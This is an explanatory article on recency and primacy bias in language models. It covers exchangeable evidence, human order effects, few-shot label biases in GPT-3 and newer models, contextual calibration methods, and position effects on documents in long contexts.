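# Recency bias in language models: in-context learning and agents that act on a stream of information

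## What recency bias is, and when favouring recent information is correct

Recency bias is the tendency to give later information more weight than the task justifies. Psychologists first described it in people, who remember the end of a list better than its middle and often let the latest evidence sway their judgement too much. Large language models show related tendencies when they work from a prompt, a set of documents or a long record of their own actions. They also show the opposite, primacy bias, which is giving earlier information too much weight.

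### How a language model uses its context

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the calculation again. The model's context is the text it reads before producing its next output, including instructions, documents and whatever it has written so far.

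Attention carries information forward from earlier text. In each layer, the model scores every token up to the current one, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. The scores depend on what the tokens are and, in most designs, on how far apart they are, so a fact's position in the context can affect how much it contributes to the answer.

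In in-context learning, a model adapts to a task from examples or data in its context, with no change to its weights (the numbers set by training). The best-known form is the few-shot prompt, which shows a few solved examples before the new case. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that uses film reviews. The prompt labels "Subpar acting" as Negative and "Beautiful film" as Positive, then leaves the label for "Amazing" blank. The model fills the blank with whichever of the two labels is more probable as the next token.

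An agent is a language model that acts in steps, reading the result of each action before choosing the next. *A Tutorial on Cognitive Biases in Agentic AI-Driven 6G Autonomous Networks* (Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that manage mobile networks in a loop of perceiving, reasoning, planning and acting. Such an agent might read traffic measurements, change a setting, and read the measurements again. Its trajectory is the full record of its observations, reasoning and actions in one run. In a simple agent, the trajectory accumulates in the context, and the model writes each new step directly after the latest ones.

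### Exchangeable evidence as the test

We can call a weight excessive only if we know the right weight. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, which gives the belief that a consistent reasoner should hold after seeing some evidence. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, and every possible bias is equally plausible before the first flip (a uniform prior). The coin lands tails five times and then heads five times. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) sets out the calculation for this kind of problem, in which the updated belief depends only on the number of heads and the number of tails. The average of that belief, called the posterior mean, is (heads + 1)/(flips + 2). Here it is (5 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 0.5, and it would be the same if the five heads had come first. A reasoner who used only the last five flips would put the chance of heads at 6/7 if the heads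 came last and at 1/7 if they came first.

Observations like these flips are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, formally define this as the joint probability p(Z₁, …, Zₙ) staying the same under every reordering of the n observations. Independent draws from one fixed source meet this condition. Cards dealt from a shuffled pack also meet it, although they are not independent, since each card dealt changes what is left. The paper's example is a headache trial with 100 patients, half on a new drug and half on ibuprofen. The order in which a forecaster fills in patients 51 and 100 has no bearing on whether the drug works, so a model whose forecast depends on that order must be wrong for at least one of the two orders.

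Bruno de Finetti proved that if someone's probabilities for an indefinitely long series don't depend on its order, a property called exchangeability, they behave as if they were using Bayes' rule to estimate a fixed hidden quantity, such as a coin's bias, from some prior belief about it. It follows that if a language model treats data as exchangeable, its predictions should not drift, on average, after it generates further data points itself. Falck and colleagues tested this on Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and found that the predictions did drift in some settings.

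Experimenters can also test for order effects directly by shuffling the evidence and checking whether the answer changes. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) compares language models that estimate an unknown function from a few measurements with a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for the same task. The Gaussian process ended in the same state whatever order the measurements came in, while the language model could end in different states.

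A failed test shows that order matters, but the model may favour either the earliest or the latest information. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) placed one short piece of evidence at position 1, 4, 7 or 10 in a context of ten items and filled the other slots with identical neutral padding. Four model configurations, including Qwen3 with and without its thinking mode, showed primacy, meaning that the evidence moved the stated belief further when it came first.

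Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, used one scale to measure whether players favoured recent or earlier observations. Humans and models pressed four buttons, one of which showed red nine times in ten while the others showed red half the time, and then had to name the odd one. The researchers estimated a memory parameter, β, for each player. When β is zero, every observation counts in full. A positive β makes observations fade as they age, and a negative β makes each new observation count for less than the one before it. The best players, both human and model, had a β close to zero, and models moved towards zero when they reasoned at length before answering. In one game, the evidence switched from favouring button C to favouring button A around round 11. The open model gpt-oss-20b switched to A when set to high reasoning effort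 but stayed with C to the end at low effort.

### When the latest data deserve more weight

All of this assumes that the source doesn't change. Gupta and colleagues also built a series in which it does: 50 flips of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, then 50 flips of one that lands heads 25% of the time. Someone who weights all 100 flips equally will estimate the chance of heads at about 50%, which is wrong for both coins and a poor forecast for flip 101. When the source changes, older data should count for less, and after an abrupt switch like this one they should count for nothing. Whether favouring recent data is a bias therefore depends on how the source behaves.

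Whether to favour recent information also depends on the question. Rottman and Zhang (2025), in *Learning about causal relations that change over time*, give the example of diphenhydramine, an allergy drug that makes many people drowsy until they grow tolerant to it over several days. Someone predicting whether today's pill will make them drowsy should give more weight to the last few days, but should count every day equally when reporting how often the drug has done so since the first pill. People can make this distinction. In an earlier experiment that Rottman and Zhang describe, participants roughly averaged over all the data when they judged the strength of a cause, but gave more weight to recent data when they predicted the effect.

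Often a reasoner hasn't been told whether the source is stable, and the order of the data is then evidence about whether it is. *On the Detection of Concept Changes in Time-Varying Data Stream* (2012) describes an algorithm that tests incoming data for exchangeability and treats a clear failure as the sign of a change. The ten coin flips above are slightly suspicious, because only two of the 252 ways to arrange five heads and five tails put all of one kind before all of the other. A reasoner who can't be sure the coin stayed the same could reasonably suspect a switch and move the estimate towards the recent flips. If a model does the same in an experiment, the result shows a bias only if the prompt or the nature of the task rules out a switch, and not every experiment on language models takes care to ensure this.

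### Order effects in people

The vocabulary comes from two lines of psychological research, one on memory and one on judgement. In free recall experiments on memory, people hear a list of words and then recall as many as they can in any order. Bennet Murdock's 1962 study, summarised in Simply Psychology's *Serial Position Effect (Glanzer & Cunitz, 1966)*, tested 103 students from an introductory psychology course. Plotting recall against position in the list gives the serial position curve, which is high for the last words (the recency effect), fairly high for the first (the primacy effect) and low in the middle. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) reports that language models trained on free recall also develop a primacy effect. But forgetting the middle of a list is not an error of judgement, and we can learn little from such a curve about how someone weighs evidence they can still see.

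Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's belief-adjustment model, published in 1992, describes human judgement. *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, by Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues, explains that people who give an estimate after each piece of evidence start from their current belief (the anchor) and adjust it. The same piece of contrary evidence lowers a high anchor more than a low one. A simplified example shows why this produces recency. In it, a favourable item closes 40% of the gap between the current belief and certainty, and an unfavourable item removes 40% of the current belief. Starting from 0.5, good news raises the belief to 0.70 and bad news then cuts it to 0.42. If the bad news comes first, the belief falls to 0.30 and then rises to 0.58. In both cases, the belief ends up shifted in the direction of the last item. The order of two favourable items doesn't affect the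 result, because each closes a fixed proportion of the remaining gap.

That matches the model's predictions. *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993) reports that the model predicts strong recency when evidence conflicts and no order effect when all the evidence points one way. The model also predicts primacy when people give a single judgement at the end of a short series of simple items, because the first item becomes the anchor for everything after it. Experiments have supported the recency prediction. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found recency with conflicting evidence. The effect was stronger when the items differed more in value, and some of it remained even after participants had received training meant to help them with the task.

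Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, measured recency bias in a task where order should not have mattered. Participants saw eight beads drawn one at a time from a hidden box, which held either mostly blue or mostly green beads, and estimated after each bead which box it was. Some sequences were mirror images of each other, and people ended up more confident when the beads that favoured the true box came late. The researchers attribute this to people giving their previous belief less than full weight each time they update it. With a weight of 0.88, the value used in their simulations, the first of eight beads counts about 41% as much as the last (0.88⁷).

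Wilder, Jones and Mozer describe a tradition that treats people's recency effects as adaptation to a changing world, which helps in everyday life but leads to errors in laboratory tasks. Ashinoff and colleagues found some support for a different account, in which people hold their earlier belief only imprecisely and so sensibly give it less weight. The distinction matters for language models because their context usually still contains the old evidence word for word.

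### Four effects under one name

Research on language models uses "recency bias" for at least four things.

One form of recency bias is a position effect, in which the output changes only because an item is nearer the end of the context. Zhao and colleagues' original definition, a tendency to repeat answers that appear towards the end of the prompt, describes this form. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) measures it as a "recency gap", the model's recall of facts near the question minus its recall of those at the opening, and reports a case where the gap is negative. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that the shape of the effect varies with the model, the context length and the task. The effect has also weakened in the strongest systems. *On the Position Bias of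 Large Language Models* (2026) finds it pronounced in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters and almost absent in thinking models, which reason at length before they answer.

A model can also favour an item because of its stated date, wherever the item appears. Swapping the order of two dated documents separates this from a position effect, because a preference based on date will follow the newer document, while one based on position will stay with the last slot. Preferring the newer document is right for a question about the current prime minister, but pointless for one about the boiling point of water. *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) asked models to classify questions by how quickly their answers go out of date. Adding a description of the time and circumstances generally helped when the correct class depended on them, but could mislead models when it didn't.

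The fading of old evidence concerns tasks where a model must combine many observations into one estimate, as with the coin and the beads. Researchers often summarise it with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight of old evidence each time a new observation arrives. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured a similar quantity, the share of a model's initial leaning that remains after a tool or a user proposes an answer. A rational reasoner would give the initial leaning a weight of one, but nine models gave it weights between 0.20 and 0.65 on arithmetic questions. If a model applied a weight of 0.65 at every new message, a belief would have about a quarter of its proper weight after three messages.

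Imitating recent steps is mainly a problem for agents. If an agent has just run the same failing command four times, its context is in effect a few-shot prompt for running it a fifth time. Guiomar and colleagues' model of the button game has a separate term for this, choice inertia, which raises the chance of pressing the last button again regardless of the evidence. Choice inertia was largest in several of the weakest players and tended to shrink with extended reasoning.

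Failing to retrieve the current value of something that has been updated is a different problem from these four. If a patient's log holds twenty blood-pressure readings and the question is what the latest one was, only the last reading matters, so a model can err only by favouring it too little. This failure is common. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026), all 39 models tested lost more accuracy when recalling the latest value than when recalling the initial one.

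## Few-shot labels: the pull of the last example, and calibration as a fix

In 2021, reordering the few solved examples in a prompt could greatly change the results from GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model. Zhao and colleagues found three causes of this instability, including recency bias.

### How the last label pulled GPT-3

Most of their tests of order used SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews. The prompt showed four sentences labelled positive or negative, then a new one for the model to label. The researchers drew ten random sets of four examples and tested all 24 orders of each on a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters (weights). Changing only the order could move accuracy from 54.3%, barely better than guessing, to 93.4%. Order could matter at least as much as the choice of examples.

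One prompt had only two examples, a negative review of a Disney sequel and a positive review of an independent film. GPT-3 labelled 88.5% of the test sentences correctly when the negative review came first, but only 51.3% when the positive review came first.

Accuracy doesn't show which way the errors go, so the researchers also counted how often GPT-3 answered Positive. Half the test sentences were positive and half were negative, so an unbiased model would have split its answers about evenly. When the prompt showed two positive examples followed by two negative ones, GPT-3 heavily favoured Negative. When three positive examples came before a single negative one, it answered Negative almost 90% of the time, so the last label outweighed the three before it.

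The pull also appeared in tasks without a fixed set of labels. In a test of factual recall, the prompt gave four completed facts and then an unfinished one, such as "Obama was born in". GPT-3 often reused an answer from one of the examples. It gave the first example's answer 8.5 percentage points more often than that answer was correct. The excess was 8.3 points for the second example, 14.3 for the third and 16.1 for the fourth.

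### Majority labels and common words

Besides recency bias, GPT-3 showed majority label bias, a preference for whichever label appears most often in the prompt. In the simplest case, the prompt contains one example and the model keeps repeating its label. On DBPedia, a task of sorting texts into 14 topics, this lowered the 2.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one. *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Language Models* (2021) reports a related problem in XGLM, a multilingual model whose results varied much less from one random draw of examples to the next when every label appeared equally often.

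Common token bias comes from training rather than the prompt. GPT-3 tended to output words that are frequent in ordinary text. On DBPedia, it predicted the topic "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the two were equally common in the data. Across the 14 topics, the frequency of a label's name on the web correlated at 0.67 with how often GPT-3 predicted it.

Favouring the majority label is sometimes reasonable. If the examples are a random sample, a label that is common in the prompt is probably common in the task too, so it makes sense to lean towards it a little. Favouring the most recent label isn't justified in this case, because when examples are drawn independently, the last is no more informative about the task than the first.

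The three biases can also cancel out, which probably explains why, with two reviews, one order worked very well and the other failed. Recency alone would have tilted the answers towards the last label in each order, and both should have suffered. A constant bias towards Negative would produce the observed pattern, since a positive last example would offset it and a negative one would add to it.

### Good orders do not transfer between models

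Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, ran a similar experiment on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with 0.1 to 175 billion parameters. They took four SST-2 sentences, two of each label, and tried all 24 orders. The largest GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) reached over 90% accuracy with the best orders, comparable to models trained on more than 60,000 labelled sentences, but was close to chance with others. Order often affected larger models less, but on some tasks it still had a large effect even on models with billions of parameters. Adding more examples to GPT-2's prompts raised accuracy but did not reliably reduce the variation between orders.

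Recency does not seem to fully explain why the order of examples matters. If it did, one arrangement of labels, perhaps an alternating one, might be expected to work best on every model, but Lu and colleagues found that none of the six possible label patterns was consistently best. How well a particular order of examples worked also depended on the model. One order scored 88.7% on the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% on the next size down. When they ranked the 24 orders by accuracy on the 2.7-billion and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.05.

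This is weaker evidence against a general recency bias than it looks. Two models with the same recency bias could rank the orders in opposite ways, because a model that leans towards Negative does best when positive examples come last, while one that leans towards Positive does best when negative examples do. Testing for a shared bias would require comparing the direction in which each order pushes the answers, as the GPT-3 study did, and not just the accuracies.

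Most of the failing orders did have something in common, which was that the model gave nearly every sentence the same label. Lu and colleagues used this to pick good orders without any further labelled data. For each of the 24 orders, they had the model write a new example of its own. They threw away the labels it had written, since these might be wrong, and pooled the sentences into a probing set. They then used each order to label the whole probing set and scored it by the entropy of the result:

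score = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

Here p(v) is the share of sentences that received label v, and the sum runs over all labels. If the model labels 12 of 24 sentences Positive under a given order, that order scores 0.69, the maximum for two labels. If it labels 22 of them Positive, the order scores 0.29. The researchers kept the four highest-scoring orders.

Over eleven classification tasks, this method improved accuracy by an average of 13% in relative terms. On SST-2, the largest GPT-2 went from 66.8% to 81.8%, compared with 86.1% for the four orders that were best in hindsight. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 stayed at 93.9%, where there was little room to improve. The method selects for an even spread of labels even when the true spread is uneven. This may be why the smallest GPT-2 fell from 49.2% to 46.1% on TREC, a task of sorting questions by type in which some types are much more common than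 others. The method also takes a lot of computation to set up. With 24 orders and one probe from each, the model has to label 576 inputs before the real ones. Eight examples have 40,320 possible orders, so a user can only try a sample. The search looks for an order in which the recency bias does little harm, but it leaves the bias itself unchanged.

### How much each position counts

Nguyen and Wong (2023), in *In-context Example Selection with Influences*, measured how an example's influence varies with its position in the prompt. They define influence as the average accuracy of prompts that include the example minus the average accuracy of prompts that don't. They put 100 examples from CB, a task of judging whether one statement follows from another, into four-example prompts for OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta. They then ran all 24 orders and estimated each example's influence at each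 position.

The size of the influence rose steadily from the first position to the last, with a difference of 2% between the two. That is small compared with GPT-3's swings on SST-2, but the 2% is an average over many examples, while the swings compare the best order with the worst. The estimates were also most spread out at the last position, so helpful and misleading examples both had their largest effects there.

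Attention heads are part of the cause. Each layer of a model has several, and each computes its own attention weights. In *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, Yu and Ananiadou (2024) studied these heads in two open models, Llama-7B and GPT-J. They replaced the usual labels with "foo" and "bar", so the models could learn the labels' meanings only from the prompt. In each model, six heads mainly supported "foo" and six mainly supported "bar". Disabling the six that supported the correct label cut average accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%.

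According to Yu and Ananiadou, these heads compare the new sentence with each example and copy the examples' labels in proportion to the match. Majority label bias arises because a label with more examples gets more attention in total. Recency bias arises because the attention score also depends on position and favours later labels. When they removed the positional part of the score from these heads, the standard deviation of accuracy across four example orders fell by 23.4% in Llama-7B and 10.6% in GPT-J. Most of the order effect remained, which they attribute to earlier layers, where position also affects how much of each example the model mixes into its representation of the new sentence.

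### Newer models and longer prompts

GPT-3, OPT and the first Llama are now several generations old, so Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, provide a useful update. They examined three newer models with 3 to 4 billion parameters (Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B), using prompts of up to twelve examples. They found heads that match the new sentence to the examples and copy the labels, much as in the older models. They also found about two dozen heads, which they call brakes, that lower the probability of whichever label came last. When they disabled the brakes, the models favoured the most recent label. These models therefore still have a pull towards the last example, but training has produced heads that counteract it. The brakes also make the models less decisive, since disabling them nearly tripled the average margin between the right label and the wrong one.

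That counterweight doesn't protect small models from every prompt. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families eight examples with the same label, then tested them on items whose correct label was the other one. For example, a model might see eight descriptions labelled "cat" and then have to label "barks, fetches sticks". All six models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, scored 12% or less. Qwen3-8B scored 0%, compared with 42% when one of the eight examples had the other label and 86% when the labels were balanced. This is an extreme case of majority label bias. The comparison varies how many labels agree rather than where the odd one appears, so it doesn't measure recency.

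These six were base models, which had not had the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. Assistant versions showed gaps of 52 to 87 points when Liu gave them the same plain prompts. Using the chat format that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was built for narrowed its gap to 18 points, but the benefit varied between model families.

Some recent studies report an advantage for the first position, but they differ in what they move. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, kept five examples in a fixed order and moved the whole block to the start or end of the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's message), or to before or after the question in the user's message. They tested ten open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and describe the result as a primacy bias. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, average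 accuracy was 68.9%, 69.5% and 68.7% for the three placements before the question, and 45.2% for the one after it. The first three did not differ significantly, so the harm on this test came from putting the examples after the question, where they also separated the question from its answer. Llama 3 70B did best on several tasks with the examples immediately before the question.

Cobbina and Zhou also cite an earlier study in which ChatGPT favoured the labels that came first in a list of options. This is a primacy effect, but it concerns the order of possible answers, not the order of solved examples. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open multilingual models, also varies the position of the answer options in questions without examples. It reports that the effects are smaller in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions. *Order Matters* (2025), which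 compares the effect of example order with that of example choice, attributes GPT-3's instability to over-reliance on early examples, whereas Zhao and colleagues found over-reliance on late ones.

There is less evidence on long prompts. Zhao and colleagues still saw large variation with 16 examples. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (Schoch and Ji, 2025) cites two studies from 2022 and 2023 that found less sensitivity to order with longer contexts. But other label problems can remain as examples are added. Liu's Pythia-1B still scored 0% with 16 examples of one label, and Liu leaves open whether far more examples would help. None of these experiments tested label order in prompts with hundreds of examples.

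### Contextual calibration step by step

The GPT-3 study also proposed a fix. The three biases usually combined to shift the probabilities of all inputs towards the same label. With one SST-2 prompt, GPT-3 gave both good and bad reviews a high probability of Positive, though the probability was higher for good ones. If it had answered Positive only when that probability was above 68%, instead of the usual 50%, it would have been right 94% of the time.

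Finding the best cut-off normally takes labelled data, but contextual calibration estimates it by having the model label an input with no content. The user leaves the examples unchanged, replaces the new case with "N/A", and rescales the label probabilities to sum to one. With two labels, an unbiased model should give each 50%. With the two-example prompt about "Subpar acting" and "Beautiful film", GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being Positive.

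The correction then applies to every real input. If p is the list of label probabilities for that input, the paper's general formula is:

q = softmax(Wp + b)

W is a table of multipliers, b is a list of amounts to add, and softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that sum to one. Zhao and colleagues set b to zero and allow W only one multiplier per label, which is 1 divided by that label's probability for the content-free input. This divides each label's probability by its probability for "N/A", and the method picks the label with the largest result. Softmax doesn't change which number is largest, so they leave it out when making predictions.

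Suppose the model gives "N/A" a probability of 0.7 for Positive and 0.3 for Negative. It then reads a real review and gives it 0.6 and 0.4. Without calibration, the answer is Positive. With calibration:

- Positive: 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.86
- Negative: 0.4 / 0.3 = 1.33

Calibration changes the answer to Negative. The model gave Positive a lower probability for the review than for an empty input, so the review counts as evidence for Negative. Rescaling the two results to sum to one gives 0.39 for Positive and 0.61 for Negative. Applying softmax, as in the formula, gives 0.38 and 0.62.

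With two labels, calibration only moves the cut-off. The prediction is positive only if p/0.7 is greater than (1 − p)/0.3, or p > 0.7. The new cut-off is always the probability that the positive label received on the content-free input. The researchers also tried subtracting the content-free probabilities instead of dividing by them. This gives the same cut-off for two labels, so the two methods can disagree only when there are three or more possible answers. Division worked better for classification. Subtraction worked better when the answer could begin with any of about 50,000 tokens, probably because division greatly boosts tokens whose content-free probability is almost zero.

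Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities from three dummy inputs: "N/A", an empty string and a mask placeholder. The choice of dummy input had some effect on accuracy. On SST-2 with one example, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% with "the" as the dummy input, and 79.4% with "the man". A user has to repeat the calibration after any change to the prompt, including reordering the examples, but it takes only a few extra model calls and the result applies to every input.

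The table shows some of their results for GPT-3. Each figure is the average accuracy over five random sets of examples, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

| Task | Parameters | Examples | Uncalibrated | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AGNews) | 175 billion | 4 | 61.0% ± 10.9 | 85.9% ± 1.3 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 2.7 billion | 4 | 59.1% ± 10.2 | 79.9% ± 7.8 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 175 billion | 4 | 93.6% ± 3.3 | 94.3% ± 1.0 |
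| Text topics (DBPedia) | 2.7 billion | 1 | 25.9% ± 4.4 | 61.6% ± 2.9 |
| Question types (TREC) | 2.7 billion | 4 | 25.8% ± 11.5 | 38.6% ± 13.2 |
| Factual recall (LAMA) | 175 billion | 4 | 62.0% ± 2.4 | 61.8% ± 2.9 |
| Departure dates (ATIS) | 13 billion | 1 | 97.9% ± 0.6 | 95.5% ± 4.6 |

Calibration helped most where the model had been doing badly, and occasionally made results slightly worse where it had been doing well. On AGNews, it performed almost as well as the best multipliers found using labelled data. These figures don't isolate the effect on recency bias, because the prompts had examples in random order and often unequal numbers of each label, and calibration acts on all three biases at once.

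### Later methods and what they need

An empty input is an odd test of bias because the model will never have to label one in real use, so later methods use more realistic inputs. In 2023, Fei and colleagues introduced domain-context calibration, which builds its dummy inputs from random words in the task's own texts. This captures any preference that the subject's vocabulary creates by itself. The method needs unlabelled text from the task, and the model may still respond differently to random words than to real sentences.

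Batch calibration (Zhou et al., 2024) averages the label probabilities over a batch of real inputs instead of dummy inputs, and treats that average as the bias to remove. But the average also reflects how common each label is in the batch. Suppose an unbiased model labels a batch in which 80% of the reviews are negative, and its average probabilities are 0.2 for Positive and 0.8 for Negative. Dividing each review's probabilities by these averages would lower the cut-off for Positive from 0.5 to 0.2, so a review that the model correctly gave a 30% chance of being positive would be labelled Positive.

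Prototypical calibration also learns from unlabelled inputs, but it fits a cluster of typical probabilities for each label and assigns each new input to the closest match. The cut-off can then fall wherever the clusters separate. *Prototypical Calibration for Few-shot Learning of Language Models* (2022) compares it with contextual calibration on BLOOM, an open multilingual model. With four examples, average accuracy was 71.7% without calibration, 75.9% with contextual calibration and 78.5% with the prototypical method. With eight examples, the figures were 75.8%, 78.4% and 80.2%. But on one task with four examples, the prototypical method reached 56.8%, against 64.8% for contextual calibration. The method must also match clusters to labels without labels for those inputs, which is hard if the model barely separates the clusters.

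Another approach is to run the prompt with its examples in several orders and average the results. Averaging over all 24 orders of four examples makes the answer independent of their order but takes 24 times as many runs. Four orders are enough to put each example in each position once, which balances the effects of position but not every effect of which example follows which. *Order Matters* (2024), an unrelated paper on models that handle images as well as text, mentions a more radical version that splits a prompt with n examples into n prompts with one example each, so that there is no order to matter. But GPT-3 had the strongest tendency to repeat the preceding label when the prompt had only one example, so the set as a whole needs equal numbers of each label. Averaging over orders also leaves majority label bias and common token bias in place.

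One practical advantage of averaging is that it can work without probabilities. Every form of calibration described here needs them, and some commercial services return only text. A user can estimate a probability by asking the same question many times, but estimating a value near 0.6 to within about 5 percentage points takes roughly 100 calls per input. A majority vote over a few orderings of the examples needs fewer calls.

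Free-form answers are even harder to calibrate. Zhao and colleagues calibrated only the first token of each answer. This was reasonable for their tasks, where the first token of a name or date nearly always determined the rest, but it wouldn't help much with a summary or a computer program.

Calibration is also harder to apply to models that reason before answering. The reasoning has usually determined the label before the model writes it, so the label may have a probability of 0.99, and dividing by 0.7 won't change the outcome. Any pull from the last example would have acted earlier, on the reasoning. Given "N/A" to classify, the model may also reply that the input is missing. None of the calibration experiments described here used such a model. These models may need calibration less, since the 2026 comparison described earlier found almost no position effects in them, but that comparison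 didn't test few-shot labels.

### Errors that calibration leaves behind

Contextual calibration applies the same correction to every input, so with two labels it moves the cut-off but never changes the ranking of the inputs. If the model gives a good review a 55% chance of being positive and a bad one 75%, no cut-off can classify both correctly. In the GPT-3 example, even the ideal cut-off left 6% of the answers wrong.

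Some biases also vary from input to input. Schoch and Ji built prompts in which the examples of one label were all long and those of the other were all short. Five models with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters learned the pattern and did worse on new inputs whose length didn't match the examples of their label. In Llama 3 8B, the effect generally appeared at around 8 examples and usually grew as the number rose to 32. Calibrating with "N/A" would not fix this. Because "N/A" is very short, the model would lean towards the label with short examples, and correcting for this would push long inputs even further towards the label with long examples. Recency bias could also vary by input if the last example had a stronger pull on inputs that resembled it.

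Direct tests confirm that a good deal of the effect can persist after calibration. In Liu's experiments with eight identical labels, a 40-point gap remained after contextual and batch calibration. Lu and colleagues applied contextual calibration to every order of two-example prompts on the largest GPT-2. Accuracy rose considerably but still varied widely from one order to another.

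## Documents in a long context: the effect of position and the effect of date

In retrieval-augmented generation, which many AI search tools use, a search system finds documents that match the user's question and adds them to the prompt. All the examples in a few-shot prompt bear on the answer, but often only one of the retrieved documents does, and the model has to find it. The answer can depend on a document's position among the others or on how new it appears, as well as on what it says.

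### The U-shaped curve

The best-known test of position is *Lost in the Middle*, which Nelson Liu and colleagues published in 2023 (the 2025 paper on free recall has the same main title). They used 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and that a Wikipedia paragraph could answer. Each prompt contained 10, 20 or 30 short passages, followed by the question. One passage contained the answer. The rest were distractors, the most relevant passages a search system could find that did not contain it. The researchers varied the answer passage's position in the list.

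The table shows accuracy (%) with 20 passages. The last two columns give accuracy with no passages, when the model had to answer from memory, and with the answer passage alone.

| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | No passages | Answer passage alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 56.1 | 88.3 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 48.3 | 76.1 |
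| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 31.5 | 81.9 |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 35.0 | 83.4 |

Most of these figures form a U when plotted against position. GPT-3.5-Turbo lost 22 points when the answer moved from first place to tenth, where it did slightly worse than with no passages. The U combines a primacy effect with a recency effect, and the balance between them differed by model. GPT-3.5-Turbo and LongChat did best with the answer first, MPT did best with it last, and Claude did about equally well with either.

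Raw accuracy understates the effect, because a model can answer some questions from memory wherever the passage is. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, proposes a measure that corrects for this:

share recovered = (score with the full context − score with no evidence) / (score with the evidence alone − score with no evidence)

For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the passage could add at most 32.2 points (88.3 − 56.1). The model gained 61% of that when the passage came first, 22% when it came last and −7% when it came tenth.

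Search results usually come in order of relevance, and the distractors in these prompts did too, so a model might reasonably give more weight to the top of the list. That could explain part of the advantage of first place. When Nelson Liu and colleagues shuffled the distractors and told the models that the order was random, accuracy fell slightly for answers at the very start and rose slightly for those in the middle and at the end, but the U-shaped pattern remained. It also remained when they used random Wikipedia passages as distractors, although these were easier to rule out.

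The effect of position also depended on model size. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters had almost no primacy effect and mainly favoured the end of the context, while the versions with 13 and 70 billion parameters showed the full U-shaped curve. Earlier research had found only a recency bias in language models, and the researchers suggest this was because those models had fewer than a billion parameters.

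### What current models do

Twenty of these passages came to only about 3,000 tokens, and all the models in the table are now obsolete. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* repeated the test in October 2026 with 20 documents per question and eight newer models, run without their thinking modes. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2.

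These gaps are close to the smallest that the test could reliably detect. It used 500 questions per language, so 2.1 points is about ten questions. The gap is the best of five scores minus the worst, so it will nearly always be above zero even for an unbiased model. Still, most of the models did a little better at the two ends than in the middle, a pattern that chance alone does not explain well. The gaps were sometimes larger in other languages, exceeding 6 points for both DeepSeek models in Arabic.

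The new test used random distractors, which made it easier than the main 2023 experiment. But the 2023 models showed a U-shaped curve even with random distractors, so the easier test probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. Thinking flattened the curves further. The researchers looked at 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with thinking than without. In 38% of them, the version without thinking had failed to reconcile conflicting documents, and in 28% it had failed to pick out the most relevant one.

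Other tests from 2026 still find that accuracy clearly drops when the relevant information is in the middle of the context. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) reports a U-shaped curve for three sizes of Qwen3 on the lost-in-the-middle task. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses from a fixed list of options instead of writing free text. The task was to find one supporting sentence in a text of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. All three models were least accurate when the sentence was near the middle, where Jev's accuracy fell to 80.4%. This comparison is less controlled than the others because the researchers grouped questions by where the sentence already was instead of moving it to different positions.

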